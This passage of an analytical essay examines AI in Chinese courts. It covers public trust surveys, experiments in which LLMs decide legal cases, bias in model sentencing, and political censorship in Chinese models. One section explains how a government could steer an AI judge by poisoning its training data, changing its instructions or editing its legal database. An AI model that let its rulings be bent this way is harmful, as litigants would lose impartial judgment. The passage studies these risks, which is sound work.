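The spread of sentences doesn't show whether judges are impartial or obedient either. If every first-time thief who steals 5,000 yuan gets eight months, judges may be applying the law evenly or following a number set from above. Researchers would learn more by measuring who wins cases between local and outside companies. If software reduces local interference, outside suppliers should start winning more of their claims against companies like the cement maker. Zuo cites earlier work finding that reforms which made Chinese judges more independent reduced local protectionism.

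Citizens' lawsuits against officials are harder to interpret. If villagers began to win more often against county governments, judges might have become braver, or Beijing might be using the courts to discipline local officials, as it hoped to do when it set up administrative courts in the 1980s. Victories in cases where national leaders wanted the villagers to lose would be a better sign of independence.

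### What litigants may gain

More obedient judges could still help most people who go to court. The great majority of Chinese cases are routine, like the earlier dispute over whether a hotel must pay for its chairs, and national leaders have no interest in who wins them. If the main threats to an honest judgment are the hotel owner's friends and an inexperienced judge, closer supervision might protect the furniture maker from both. People without money or connections would probably gain the most.

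Zheng gives several reasons for courts to treat similar cases alike, even in a country without binding precedent. Doing so is fairer to people in the same position and lets them predict how a court will rule. Suppose two drivers suffer the same injury, one in a rich city and the other in a poor county. If the law entitles both to the same compensation, neither should get less because of where the accident happened.

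The gains may be smaller than this suggests. Liebman thinks AI is most useful in the cases that need it least, because judges already handled many routine cases in standard ways. Consistency also hurts people whose cases are unusual. According to Luo, litigants have reported that keyword-based filing systems may reject complex or unconventional claims, which a judge may then never consider.

Even so, a fair assessment should compare smart courts with China's earlier courts, where leaders could change a judgment without leaving much trace. Recorded supervision is probably better for the supplier, and perhaps sometimes for the villagers. Some leaders hesitated to intervene simply because they had to record it. The gains could be large, but nobody seems to have measured how much the software contributes to them.

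### How much outsiders can check

Publishing judgments online can protect judges. Liebman explained in an interview that a judge under pressure could say the decision was going online and nothing could be done about it. Lawyers and judges also told researchers that publicity made courts more careful. By the time of the interview, Chinese courts had posted more than 100 million documents online, which Liebman considered remarkable for an authoritarian country.

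The number of judgments Chinese courts published fell by about three-quarters between 2020 and 2023 and has only partly recovered. Supervisors can still compare judges across the country in the staff-only database, but lawyers and researchers see a smaller share of the judgments. Judges who refuse a favor by saying the judgment will go online are also less convincing now that fewer judgments are published.

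Missing judgments are especially misleading when courts don't withhold them at random. Some are missing for innocent reasons, since courts are not supposed to publish most family cases or mediated settlements, and uploading takes time. But Liebman saw fairly good evidence that sensitive cases, such as those involving powerful companies, were often missing.

Selective publication can distort how often citizens appear to win lawsuits against officials. Suppose citizens win 200 of 1,000 such lawsuits, or 20%. The courts publish 540 of the 800 judgments in favor of officials but only 60 of the 200 in favor of citizens. An outsider would conclude that citizens win 10% of the time, because they won 60 of the 600 published cases. If courts later published everything, citizens' success rate would appear to double even though no judge had changed a decision.

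The decline in published judgments makes the newest systems much harder to study. Zuo's documents end in 2021, before the worst of the decline. Shenzhen's courts began using their LLM in 2024, just as publication was recovering from its lowest point, so a later change in published judgments could come from the model or from the choice of which judgments to publish.

Outsiders can't easily examine the software either. Liebman contrasted China with the United States, where academics, journalists and campaigners have tested the programs courts use to predict dangerousness. He said people in China were not yet even asking how to check whether an algorithm was correct. Since then, Liu has studied Shenzhen's system and Wu and Lin have analysed data from Shanghai's prosecutors, but this research depended on access that officials could have refused. Liu now recommends that courts publish all their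 judgments online. That would let outsiders look for patterns of bias without permission, though they still couldn't see which cases the software had flagged or what a court leader had done about them.

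## Do people think AI decisions are fairer?

Chinese internet users seem to like having technology in their courts, but most would trust a lawyer's advice over a computer's. Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, surveyed 1,050 of them online in early 2020. About 90% were interested in having a machine predict the outcome of their own disputes. But when asked whom they would trust if an algorithm and a lawyer disagreed, 56% chose the lawyer and 26% the algorithm. The rest had no clear preference.

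People who chose the lawyer mentioned practical know-how, mental agility and personal accountability. Those who chose the algorithm thought it was more objective because it had no interests or emotions.

In the same survey, 88% expected big data and machine learning to make legal outcomes more determinate, meaning the law would settle more clearly who wins. This doesn't show that they expected fairer outcomes, since a court that always ruled for the government would be perfectly predictable. The question about the lawyer doesn't measure fairness either, because a lawyer works for one side. People may prefer a lawyer's advice to a computer's and still doubt human judges.

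Chen and Li also interviewed 114 people at a legal aid clinic in Shanghai between late 2019 and early 2020. If software and a lawyer disagreed, 49 said they would believe the lawyer, 20 said the software, and 34 were unsure. Several wanted an adviser they could talk to. One young woman objected that software was "one-way," which was true of most legal software at the time but isn't true of an LLM.

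Publishing judgments online was the most popular technology in the survey, and one of the simplest. Over 90% of the internet users thought it had raised public confidence in the justice system, as did 83 of the 110 legal aid clients who answered. One woman, whose company had dismissed her after she became pregnant, said that employers frighten workers by boasting of their connections in the courts. She thought openness would make the threat less convincing. Despite this support, Chinese courts now publish far fewer judgments.

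Public opinion of court technology may not depend much on whether it works. In Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China*, an interview about the research, Chen says that judges found the similar cases that software suggested too loosely related to help, and that the courts' success with AI is "a little overblown." But most people never see a court from the inside and rely on the stories they hear.

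A more recent survey looks much less favorable. Yicai reports that in 2025 fewer than 20% of Chinese internet users were willing to trust LLMs in the justice system. The questions differed too much from those asked in 2020 to show whether opinion has changed. Someone can expect machine learning to make the law more predictable without trusting an LLM with a case. To measure a trend, researchers would need to repeat the same question over several years.

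### Who would rather face a computer?

*Who Prefers AI to Humans?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) uses a 2021 survey of 1,042 Chinese city residents to study who would rather have their credit assessed by AI than by a person. Communist Party members and people with relatives in government institutions tended to prefer a person. So did college-educated people, compared with those who had only finished high school. People who knew more about current affairs tended to prefer AI.

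Fu and Liu suggest that educated people prefer human assessors because a human is more likely to recognise their advantages. The same reasoning may apply to political connections. Suppose two shopkeepers with the same income and debts apply for a loan, and one has a cousin in the district government. That connection might influence a loan officer but would not affect a decision made by software that uses only income and debts, so the other shopkeeper has good reason to prefer the software.

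Credit assessment differs from a trial because borrowers expect lenders to use a formula and don't usually expect a hearing. But the finding suggests that people's attitudes to AI depend partly on how they expect officials to treat them, which a survey average can hide.

### The gap between human and AI judges

The best evidence on how people compare human and AI judges comes from the United States. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021) ran two experiments about a fictional man, John Smith. In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 people each read one of three stories, in which John is denied a refund on a $2,500 camera, bail after police find marijuana in his car, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

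The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could see how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's, although the stories described both as highly competent. The gap was about the same for the camera as for the manslaughter sentence, which is surprising because sentencing involves moral judgment and much higher stakes.

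The second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. The gap was 0.58 points, or roughly a third of a standard deviation. That is about as large as the effect of explaining a decision in Country W, the fictional country in the Chinese legality experiment.

A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and interpretability raised them by 0.30. The researchers detected no difference in how much these helped human and AI judges. Adding up the average effects gives the following approximate ratings, compared with a human judge who holds no hearing and whose decision nobody can interpret:

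| Procedure | Human judge | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing, not interpretable | 0 | −0.58 |
| Hearing only | +0.29 | −0.29 |
| Interpretable only | +0.30 | −0.28 |
| Hearing and interpretable | +0.58 | 0 |

People therefore see an AI judge with both features as about as fair as a human judge with neither, a comparison Chen also makes in *The Appeal of Machine Justice* (HKU Bulletin, 2021). But they still consider a human judge with both features much fairer, so good procedure makes up for the use of AI only where the human procedure was worse.

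Many government offices have worse procedures than a good court. It would not be hard for AI to seem as fair as an official who decides benefit claims from the file alone and sends out refusals that nobody can understand. AI would find it harder to match a patient judge who listens to both sides and explains the result.

John's hearing before the AI consisted of speaking to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm, which supposedly evaluated his credibility and emotions. People gave the procedure credit for this hearing even though he lost and they couldn't tell whether his words could have changed the decision.

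The experiment is weaker evidence about reasons written by an LLM. People could work out from the flowchart what determined the decision, but they may not be able to do so from an LLM's reasons, and it is unclear whether they would notice the difference.

The researchers also estimated how much different beliefs explained people's preference for the human. Beliefs about accuracy explained an estimated 29% of the gap, and beliefs about whether the judge had considered all the facts explained 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to speak explained only 2%.

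If these estimates are right, people mostly worry that AI will get the answer wrong, and the gap should narrow as they come to believe AI is accurate. But the estimates assume that nothing else about the respondents influenced both their beliefs about accuracy and their ratings of fairness. That is a strong assumption, because someone who dislikes computers might rate an algorithm as both inaccurate and unfair.

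### A judge who uses AI

Chinese courts use AI to assist judges, so an experiment in which an algorithm replaces the judge is only partly relevant to them. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, also tested AI assistance. In their experiment, 1,800 Americans read about a judge who decided on bail or a sentence by relying on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or on the tool alone.

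| What the judge relied on | Legitimacy (1 to 5) | Fairness of procedure (1 to 5) | Positive words minus negative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| AI and expertise | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

For the last column, participants picked words that suited the story from a list that included "honesty" and "biased." The drop there is much steeper than in the other two columns. That may be because most of the questions behind the legitimacy and fairness scores were about judges in general, and a single story is unlikely to change those opinions much.

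On all three measures, using AI alongside expertise did less than half the damage of relying on AI alone. This suggests that a court can avoid much of the public's disapproval by announcing, as China's Supreme People's Court does, that AI only assists and the judge decides. The participants could not check how much the judge in the story relied on expertise, so a court that made the same announcement might get the same benefit even if its judges approved nearly every draft unread.

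Fine and her colleagues also report in their abstract that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. The data support a weaker claim, that Black participants gave judges somewhat higher ratings for legitimacy and fairness overall, including judges who didn't use AI. There was no clear sign that using AI lowered a judge's ratings less among Black participants than among others, although one statistical test found a more complicated pattern involving race, AI and the type of decision.

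### Studies that find no gap

Not every study finds that people prefer a human. In *Perceptions of Justice* (Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi, 2024), 209 people read about the punishment of someone who refused to clean up after a dog or who set fire to dry grass. They rated the punishment about equally fair whether a judge or an AI program had chosen it (averages of 5.2 and 5.0 out of 7). But students had recruited the participants from among their friends, families and classmates, and a study this small could easily miss a modest gap. Participants also rated the fairness of the punishment rather than of the procedure.

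Participants thought the AI's punishment would deter other dog owners more than the same punishment from a judge would, but they saw no such difference in the fire case. If that result holds up, AI might help a government deter people without making its decisions look any fairer.

*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters, such as whether to start a lawsuit. This doesn't mean they considered the automated decisions fairer, since a person might find an automatic answer to a legal question useful and still want a judge to hear the case.

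### Which part of the work the software does

People seem more willing to let software collect information than to let it decide. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) surveyed 269 Lithuanians in 2021 about four stages of a judge's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and carrying it out, which includes writing it up. For each stage, participants chose the level of automation they thought would produce the fairest verdict.

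At the first stage, 40% chose an intermediate level of automation, in which a computer filters the material and highlights what is relevant. Only 17% to 21% chose that level at the later stages, where the most common choice was a low level that leaves the judge with more control. Lawyers were especially doubtful about automating the last stage.

Barysė and Sarel suggest that people may expect judges to look for facts that confirm their first impression, and so prefer a computer to gather the evidence. People may also prefer a computer because they are used to search engines. The sample wasn't representative of Lithuania, but it included many people with experience of court.

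If people in China think like the Lithuanians in the survey, they will object more to Shenzhen's system drafting the reasons than to it summarising the file, although a bad summary is more likely than badly drafted reasons to change who wins.

People's opinions about AI can affect how legitimate they find a decision only if they know AI was involved. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of school students, describes earlier research in which university students couldn't reliably tell whether a person or an AI had graded their essays. They had noticeably less confidence in the grades once they learned that an AI had assigned them.

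Officials can avoid this reaction by not mentioning the software, as often happens with sentencing recommendations in Shanghai. But a government can't get credit for neutral software that nobody knows about. It might advertise AI in general, as China does, and say little about its use in any particular case.

### Does AI look better where people distrust officials?

AI decisions might plausibly be less popular in countries with trusted courts than in places where people expect officials to be corrupt or to favor their friends, but this also depends on whom people distrust.

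Suppose a supplier is suing a local company whose owner is an old classmate of the judge. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the judge will favor the owner and a 5% chance that the judge will make an honest mistake. She thinks software would make an honest mistake 15% of the time, and that there is a 5% chance someone has rigged it against her. If these risks don't overlap, she expects a wrong decision 35% of the time from the judge and 20% from the software, so she prefers the software.

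If she thought the chance of favoritism was only 5%, the judge's total would fall to 10%, and she would prefer the judge. She would also prefer the judge if she thought there was a 35% chance that someone had rigged the software, which would raise the software's total to 50%. Distrust of judges leads people to prefer AI only if they trust whoever controls the software more than they trust the judges.

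Some of the people Chen and Li interviewed distrusted lawyers. A young woman said that lawyers "can be bought" and might take advantage of both sides. An elderly woman trusted the software because the state had developed it, whereas she saw a lawyer's opinion as only personal. But a man who had been pursuing a case against the authorities for eight years said that courts were rigged from start to finish, so he probably would not have felt safer with software that the courts had installed.

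China's central government may be well placed to benefit from this, because research suggests that many villagers trust it more than they trust local authorities. They could see a national AI system as Beijing's way of protecting them from county officials. A government that people distrust at every level would find it harder to benefit.

Fu and Liu's survey fits the idea fairly well, since the people who preferred human assessors were those most likely to benefit from favoritism. But party members may also trust officials more than other people do, or may be used to dealing with them. The survey compares people with and without connections, so it can't show whether distrust or experience of corruption makes someone prefer AI.

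The American experiments offer only a rough test. Fine and colleagues cite a survey in which 84% of Black adults thought the justice system treats them less fairly than White people. If distrust made AI more attractive, Black participants should have objected to it less, and they didn't clearly do so. However, Black participants in this experiment rated judges as more legitimate than the other participants did, so comparing racial groups was a poor way to compare people with high and low trust.

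Chen and colleagues asked people how much they trusted legal authorities before showing them the stories, and used the answers to adjust their analysis of what caused the fairness gap. Their data is online, so other researchers could check whether the gap is smaller among people with little trust.

Even a clear result wouldn't prove that distrust was the cause, because distrustful people may differ from others in other ways. We could also learn little from it about countries where bribery in court is common. A better test would tell randomly chosen participants that judges in a fictional city had taken bribes and tell the rest that the judges were honest, then ask both groups about replacing the judges with AI. It could also vary who controlled the AI, since the supplier's choice depends on both factors.

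### How losing a real case might differ

Survey participants who read a story in which John loses his bail hearing face no consequences, whereas a real defendant who lost would go to jail. This matters because people who lose have the most reason to examine a procedure. According to earlier research that Chen and colleagues review, losers are often the ones who demand an explanation, and it satisfies them only if it seems sincere and adequate. Similarly, a chance to speak conveys respect only if people feel that someone has listened.

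A reader can't judge much of this from a short story. Someone actually in John's position would know whether the decision mentioned his strongest argument, and he might compare it with a friend's and find the same paragraphs in both. Participants in the experiments also read that the judge and the algorithm were very competent, but a real defendant would have to decide whether to believe that, perhaps just after receiving a decision that seemed wrong.

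These differences could make the gap larger or smaller. Some people who lose out may resent a machine because they can't argue with it or shame it. Others may find it less humiliating to be refused by a machine than by a person.

Ratings of fairness may also be poor predictors of what people do. Chen and Li describe a Beijing newspaper's report about a Mr Zhang, who represented a company in a lawsuit. A machine in the courthouse estimated that the company would probably lose, and he immediately asked for mediation. He only needed to think the forecast was probably right, even if he thought the machine was unfair. The newspaper was praising the machine, so the story is weak evidence of how often this happens. A study could compare settlements and appeals in courts with and without such machines.

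Experience with courts doesn't always make people more critical. In Chen and Li's survey, internet users who had been through a lawsuit were generally satisfied with the outcome, and their impressions were similar to everyone else's. Gallagher, by contrast, found disenchantment among workers at a Shanghai legal aid center. Chen and Li's survey took place many years later, and 93% of its participants lived in cities. More of them may have won or had easier disputes. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that everyone who encounters a court's software will be disappointed.

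Most of these studies are also old by the standards of AI. Apart from Fine and colleagues' experiment and the 2025 survey, all the surveys and experiments with known dates took place before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The algorithm that judged John used statistics and machine learning and couldn't hold a conversation. People today might find an LLM much more understanding, but they might also have caught one making things up.

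### From the judge to the ruler

These studies mostly measured whether people thought a decision was fair, whether they saw judges as legitimate, or whether they thought technology had improved confidence in the justice system. None of the experiments with AI judges measured what people thought of the government that had installed the AI, though a ruler wants people to accept the government as well as its courts.

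The Country W experiment did measure trust in the government, but it didn't involve AI. The largest experiments with AI took place in the United States, where people know that courts sometimes rule against the president. The gain from explaining a decision in Country W was about as large as the loss from using an algorithm in the United States. But because the experiments measured different opinions in different countries, the two effects would not necessarily cancel out if an unaccountable government used AI to explain its decisions.

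The software could even shift people's opinions of the government and the court in opposite directions. People might dislike having software decide their cases but give their leaders credit for trying to stop corruption. Or they might welcome the software at first because they distrust the county judge, and later blame Beijing for every wrong decision.

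## Would an AI judge be neutral towards those who control it?

An AI judge could be neutral in a dispute between a furniture maker and a hotel and still favor the government that runs it. Neither company can retrain the software or choose which laws it reads. But when villagers sue a county that took their land for a national railway, the county is part of the state that picked the model, wrote its instructions and can replace it.

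### How strictly models follow the law

Language models have tended to follow the law more closely than human judges who decided the same case. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided in an experiment. A trial court had convicted a commander of helping an army that committed atrocities. The main issue on appeal was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

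The precedent supported either conviction or acquittal, depending on the version of the case. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation or publicly ridiculed the tribunal, a difference with little or no legal relevance. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with about 40% of the few judges who saw that version. Overall, GPT-4o behaved more like law students who had taken the same test than like the judges. Posner and Saran count this against it, since few people would choose a student over a judge to decide their case.

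Newer models apply the law even more strictly. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more ordinary case, in which a court had to decide which state's law applied to a passenger severely injured in a car accident. Kansas capped part of her damages at $250,000, while Nebraska allowed the full $750,000. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time. The 61 federal judges who took the same test were right 52% of the time. They seem to have disliked the cap, because they applied it in only 31% of their cases, though the law required it in 46%.

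Some of those judges may not have been wrong, because in half of the versions the law was a flexible standard that a judge could reasonably have read differently from the researchers.

In both experiments the facts were already settled and the researchers supplied the relevant law. Models do worse when they have to find the law themselves. *JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) split Chinese traffic-accident lawsuits into stages, from naming the type of claim to working out the compensation. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, and in simple cases 82% of its figures for items of compensation were within 10% of the court's. But it scored only 0.535 out of 1 for citing the right articles of law, apparently from memory. Shenzhen's courts avoid some of this difficulty because their system looks up legal texts. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

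### Bias between defendants

A model can apply the law accurately in one case and still treat similar people differently across many cases. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested 16 models on sentencing in Chinese criminal cases. They started with 1,100 real judgments and changed one detail at a time, using 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or wealth, the judge's age, the level of the court, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where the attribute could legally matter, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. This gave them 177,100 versions of the facts.

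| Measure | What it captures | Result with randomness set to its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | How often the sentence changes when an irrelevant detail changes | More than 15% of cases on average |
| Bias | Whether the sentence changes in a consistent direction | Systematic in 14 of 15 models |
| Imbalanced inaccuracy | Whether the model misses the real sentence by more for some groups than for others | Significant in 14 of 15 models |

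The researchers made 96 comparisons for each model, so they had to rule out luck. At one of their thresholds, luck alone would make one comparison in ten look like bias, or about ten per model. If the comparisons were independent, luck would make 16 or more look like bias only about 3% of the time. This kind of test can detect bias in a model, but it can't measure how many months the bias adds to a sentence.

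Many of the biases resembled those of human judges. Where the defendant's sex affected sentences, women generally got shorter ones, and where household registration affected them, people registered in the countryside tended to get longer ones. The defendant's wealth affected sentences in 10 of 13 models. More accurate models tended to be more biased, probably because they had learned real courts' biases along with their sentencing. None was very accurate, and the models' sentences differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

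Newer and larger models were no fairer, but the study is weak evidence about models like GPT-5 because most of the models it tested were small or medium-sized and didn't reason step by step before answering. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) is more encouraging, because every model it covers came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. That suggests the models are consistent, but if judges as a group are too harsh on rural defendants, a model that matches their average will be too.

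### Judges with an AI assistant

Courts mostly use AI to help judges rather than replace them, and the strongest evidence on how that works comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course.

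Judges with the specific training used JudgeGPT about four times as much as those with the general course. A district with a typical share of these trained judges resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the writing in judgments was no worse and perhaps a little better. There was little sign that JudgeGPT changed how judges wrote about gender or religion.

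This is much better evidence than Shenzhen's figures, because the tool was randomly assigned to judges. The gain is far smaller than the 50% that Shenzhen's courts announced. But the number of appeals is a rough measure of whether rulings were right, and the trial did not examine whether judges with JudgeGPT ruled for or against the government more often.

### Who benefits from a strict judge

The damages cap shows what a ruler could gain from a judge who always follows the rules. Suppose the government caps compensation at 50,000 yuan for each household displaced by the railway, although each household's land is worth 200,000. Some human judges would look for a way around the cap, perhaps by ruling that an orchard doesn't count as land. An AI judge as strict as GPT-5 would apply the cap accurately and consistently, and every household would lose at least three-quarters of the value of its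 land.

Posner and Saran warn that this kind of strictness could endanger the rule of law. They draw on legal realism, which holds that judges depart from rules for moral and practical reasons, and that doing so helps keep the law acceptable to the public.

Strictness can also protect the villagers. If the decree promised them 200,000 yuan and the county paid 50,000, a strict judge would order the county to pay the rest. If the constitution guaranteed full compensation and the court could enforce it, a strict judge would strike down the limit. A strict judge therefore serves whoever writes the highest rule the court may apply, which is the ruler wherever the ruler can rewrite every rule.

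Using one model for every case also removes the disagreement among judges. Suppose ten villages bring the same claim before ten judges, and each judge has a 10% chance of ruling against the government. If the judges decide independently, the government wins all ten cases with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a single model decides all ten cases alike, and has the same 10% chance of ruling against the government, the government wins all ten 90% of the time. On average it still loses one case in ten, but it is much less likely to face an isolated defeat that the other villages could rally around. Unlike with a human judge, the government could also try the case on a private copy of the model before anyone filed it, and change something if it didn't like the answer.

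### Where a government could intervene

A government that controls an AI judge can influence the villagers' case at several points.

| Point of control | What the government could do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Train the model on judgments in which similar villagers lost |
| Instructions | Tell the model to give great weight to social stability |
| Legal database | Remove rulings that helped villagers, or add a new decree |
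| Choice of cases | Reject the claim, or send it to a hand-picked human judge |
| Power to override | Let an official replace the result |

The legal database may be the easiest of these to use, because a model that follows the law closely will also follow a selective version of it. In the war crimes experiment, replacing a precedent that supported conviction with one that supported acquittal made GPT-4o about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction. In the car accident case, GPT-5 switched which state's law it applied every time the applicable rule required it. A government could therefore change a verdict by editing the database, without altering the model.

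Instructions can affect a model's rulings just as much. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just, whereas models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law. One sentence in the settings of a court's AI could therefore decide whether law or justice counted.

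Other instructions have had much less effect. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the sympathetic commander's conviction every time. Leaving out instructions can also affect a ruling. Lawfare, an American online publication on law and security, describes a simulation in which ChatGPT and Claude ruled on the abortion case that the US Supreme Court decided in 2022. With no instructions on how to interpret the constitution, both followed precedent and upheld the right to abortion, which the real court ended.

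A government that runs an assistant for human judges also gets a record of what the judges are thinking. Mehmood and colleagues used JudgeGPT's chat logs to learn which tasks judges gave it. They did this for research, but a court president with the same access could find out, days before a ruling, that a judge had asked how to rule for the villagers.

### Official positions in a model's answers

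Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values." Companies must register a service with the internet regulator before launching it to the public, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. A system that only judges use may not need to register. But the developers of Shenzhen's court system built it on a leading Chinese model, and it may have inherited that model's political biases.

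Models from different countries can respond very differently to the same political questions. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused to answer about 60% and 36% of the time, respectively, while none of the five foreign models refused more than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

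Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the difference. But the difference was much smaller on less sensitive questions, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain most of it.

Refusals are at least easy to notice. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that Chinese models sometimes deflected political questions instead, for example by sending the user to official channels. They did this in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% of those in English. If a court's public chatbot behaved this way, it might send the villagers to a complaints office without explaining that they could sue.

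A government's official position can also shape a model's reasoning before it answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model, when asked about Taiwan, wrote in its working notes that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle." A judge who read such notes would at least see where the conclusion came from.

Chinese models differ greatly in how often they produce propaganda. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of the answers that Alibaba's Qwen gave to sensitive questions in Chinese, and in 78% of DeepSeek's. They found none in the answers from another Chinese model, GLM, 88% of which were accurate. A government may therefore be able to get a compliant model just by choosing the right supplier.

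A government can influence models it doesn't control. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found more than 3.1 million documents matching Chinese state-coordinated media in a public collection of training text. When they trained a model further on news that the state had scripted, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favorable. Scripted news had a stronger effect than other state media or ordinary Chinese web pages. Across 37 countries, commercial models also tended to give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom, although that pattern alone can't show the cause.

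None of these studies asked a model to decide a lawsuit. A model that repeats the official line on Taiwan might still calculate compensation for land correctly. Researchers could test this with Hu and colleagues' method by keeping the facts of a villagers' land dispute the same and changing only the defendant, from a private developer to a county government to a national railway. If the villagers became less likely to win as the defendant became more important to the state, the model would not be neutral.

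### Reasons that come after the verdict

In Shenzhen, the judge decides before the model drafts the reasons. Liu, who has studied the system since its early days, told Yicai that this could produce an "echo of bias," because the model always selects information and builds a tidy argument to support the judge's first decision. The judge may then become more certain of a mistake and lose the chance to notice it while writing. Liu expects the risk to grow as models get better at writing reasons, but he calls it more of a researcher's worry and says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm it.

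The same skill would help a ruler when the first decision isn't really the judge's own. Suppose a court president hints that the villagers should lose. A judge who has to write the reasons might struggle to find any, and then either resist or write a judgment so weak that a higher court notices. A model can write respectable reasons in a minute, which leaves the villagers' lawyer less to attack on appeal.

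The reasons judges give were never a reliable guide to why they decide as they do. The federal judges in the war crimes experiment favored the sympathetic commander, but none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar, the commander's character affected its answers too, though in the opposite direction, and its reasons didn't mention this either. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* argues that human explanations may be rationalisations and that a judge's mind is as much a black box as an algorithm. If so, when a model writes the reasons, courts lose less insight into judges' motives than it first appears.

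### Could a model be more independent than a judge?

An AI judge has no career to protect, no family to threaten and no use for a bribe. Suppose a government published a model along with its instructions and legal database, and then didn't change them. A county chief who wanted a local company to win would have no judge to pressure. The other side could run the same case file through its own copy of the model and check whether the court's answer matched. Tampering with a shared model may also change thousands of cases, so people are more likely to notice it than a bribe that corrupts one case.

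People can also test a model in ways that no judge would tolerate. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* gives the example of an algorithm that researchers trained on records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City. In simulations, it could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 41.9% without increasing missed court dates and new arrests. The researchers could also adjust it to treat racial groups more equally and measure any resulting loss in performance. The algorithm made one narrow prediction, so it is only a rough guide to what people could learn by testing an LLM.

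The same work is much more pessimistic about an AI judge's independence. It predicts that people would see an AI judge as less democratically legitimate than a human one, and would blame the legislature for rulings they dislike. Lawmakers would then write increasingly specific rules, leaving the AI less discretion. This could happen faster under an unchecked ruler, because even a model that never changes has to apply new laws.

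A model might also refuse improper instructions. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges consider sympathy and that it should too, it acknowledged the commander's work for reconciliation but wrote that this did not excuse his crimes. This is a small sign that a model can keep to its idea of the law when the person instructing it pushes against it. But the same instruction also made it pay less attention to precedent, so it wasn't simply defending the law.

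Developers could train a model to refuse unlawful orders, which would matter most where AI replaces officials who might have refused them. But a human judge's conscience comes partly from parents, teachers and colleagues whom the ruler never chose, while a model's refusals depend on whoever trains it. Much the same training could make a model refuse to discuss a dissident or refuse to jail one without a lawful charge, and a government that controls the training can choose which.

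## How has automated administration made official decisions look neutral?

Governments used calculations to make their choices look neutral long before they had AI. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) argues that officials rely on numbers most when they are weak. A secure elite can ask people to trust its judgment, but officials whom outsiders suspect of favoritism or private deals need a method that seems to leave no room for personal choice.

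One of his examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its plans, so the Corps gradually adopted uniform rules for comparing costs with benefits. French state engineers, who had more prestige and fewer powerful critics, also used figures but kept more room for judgment.

A judge openly makes a choice, and people are supposed to trust it as impartial because the judge has no stake in the result, has heard both sides and gives reasons. When an official uses a formula, it seems that nobody made a choice, since anyone who entered the same figures would get the same answer. A hearing then seems pointless, because nothing said there could change the calculation.

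Calculation can restrain officials. If the Corps published its rules, a railway could redo the sums and show that a favored dam would lose money. But calculation doesn't restrain officials who keep the formula secret or can change it whenever they dislike the answer.

### A risk score without a release option

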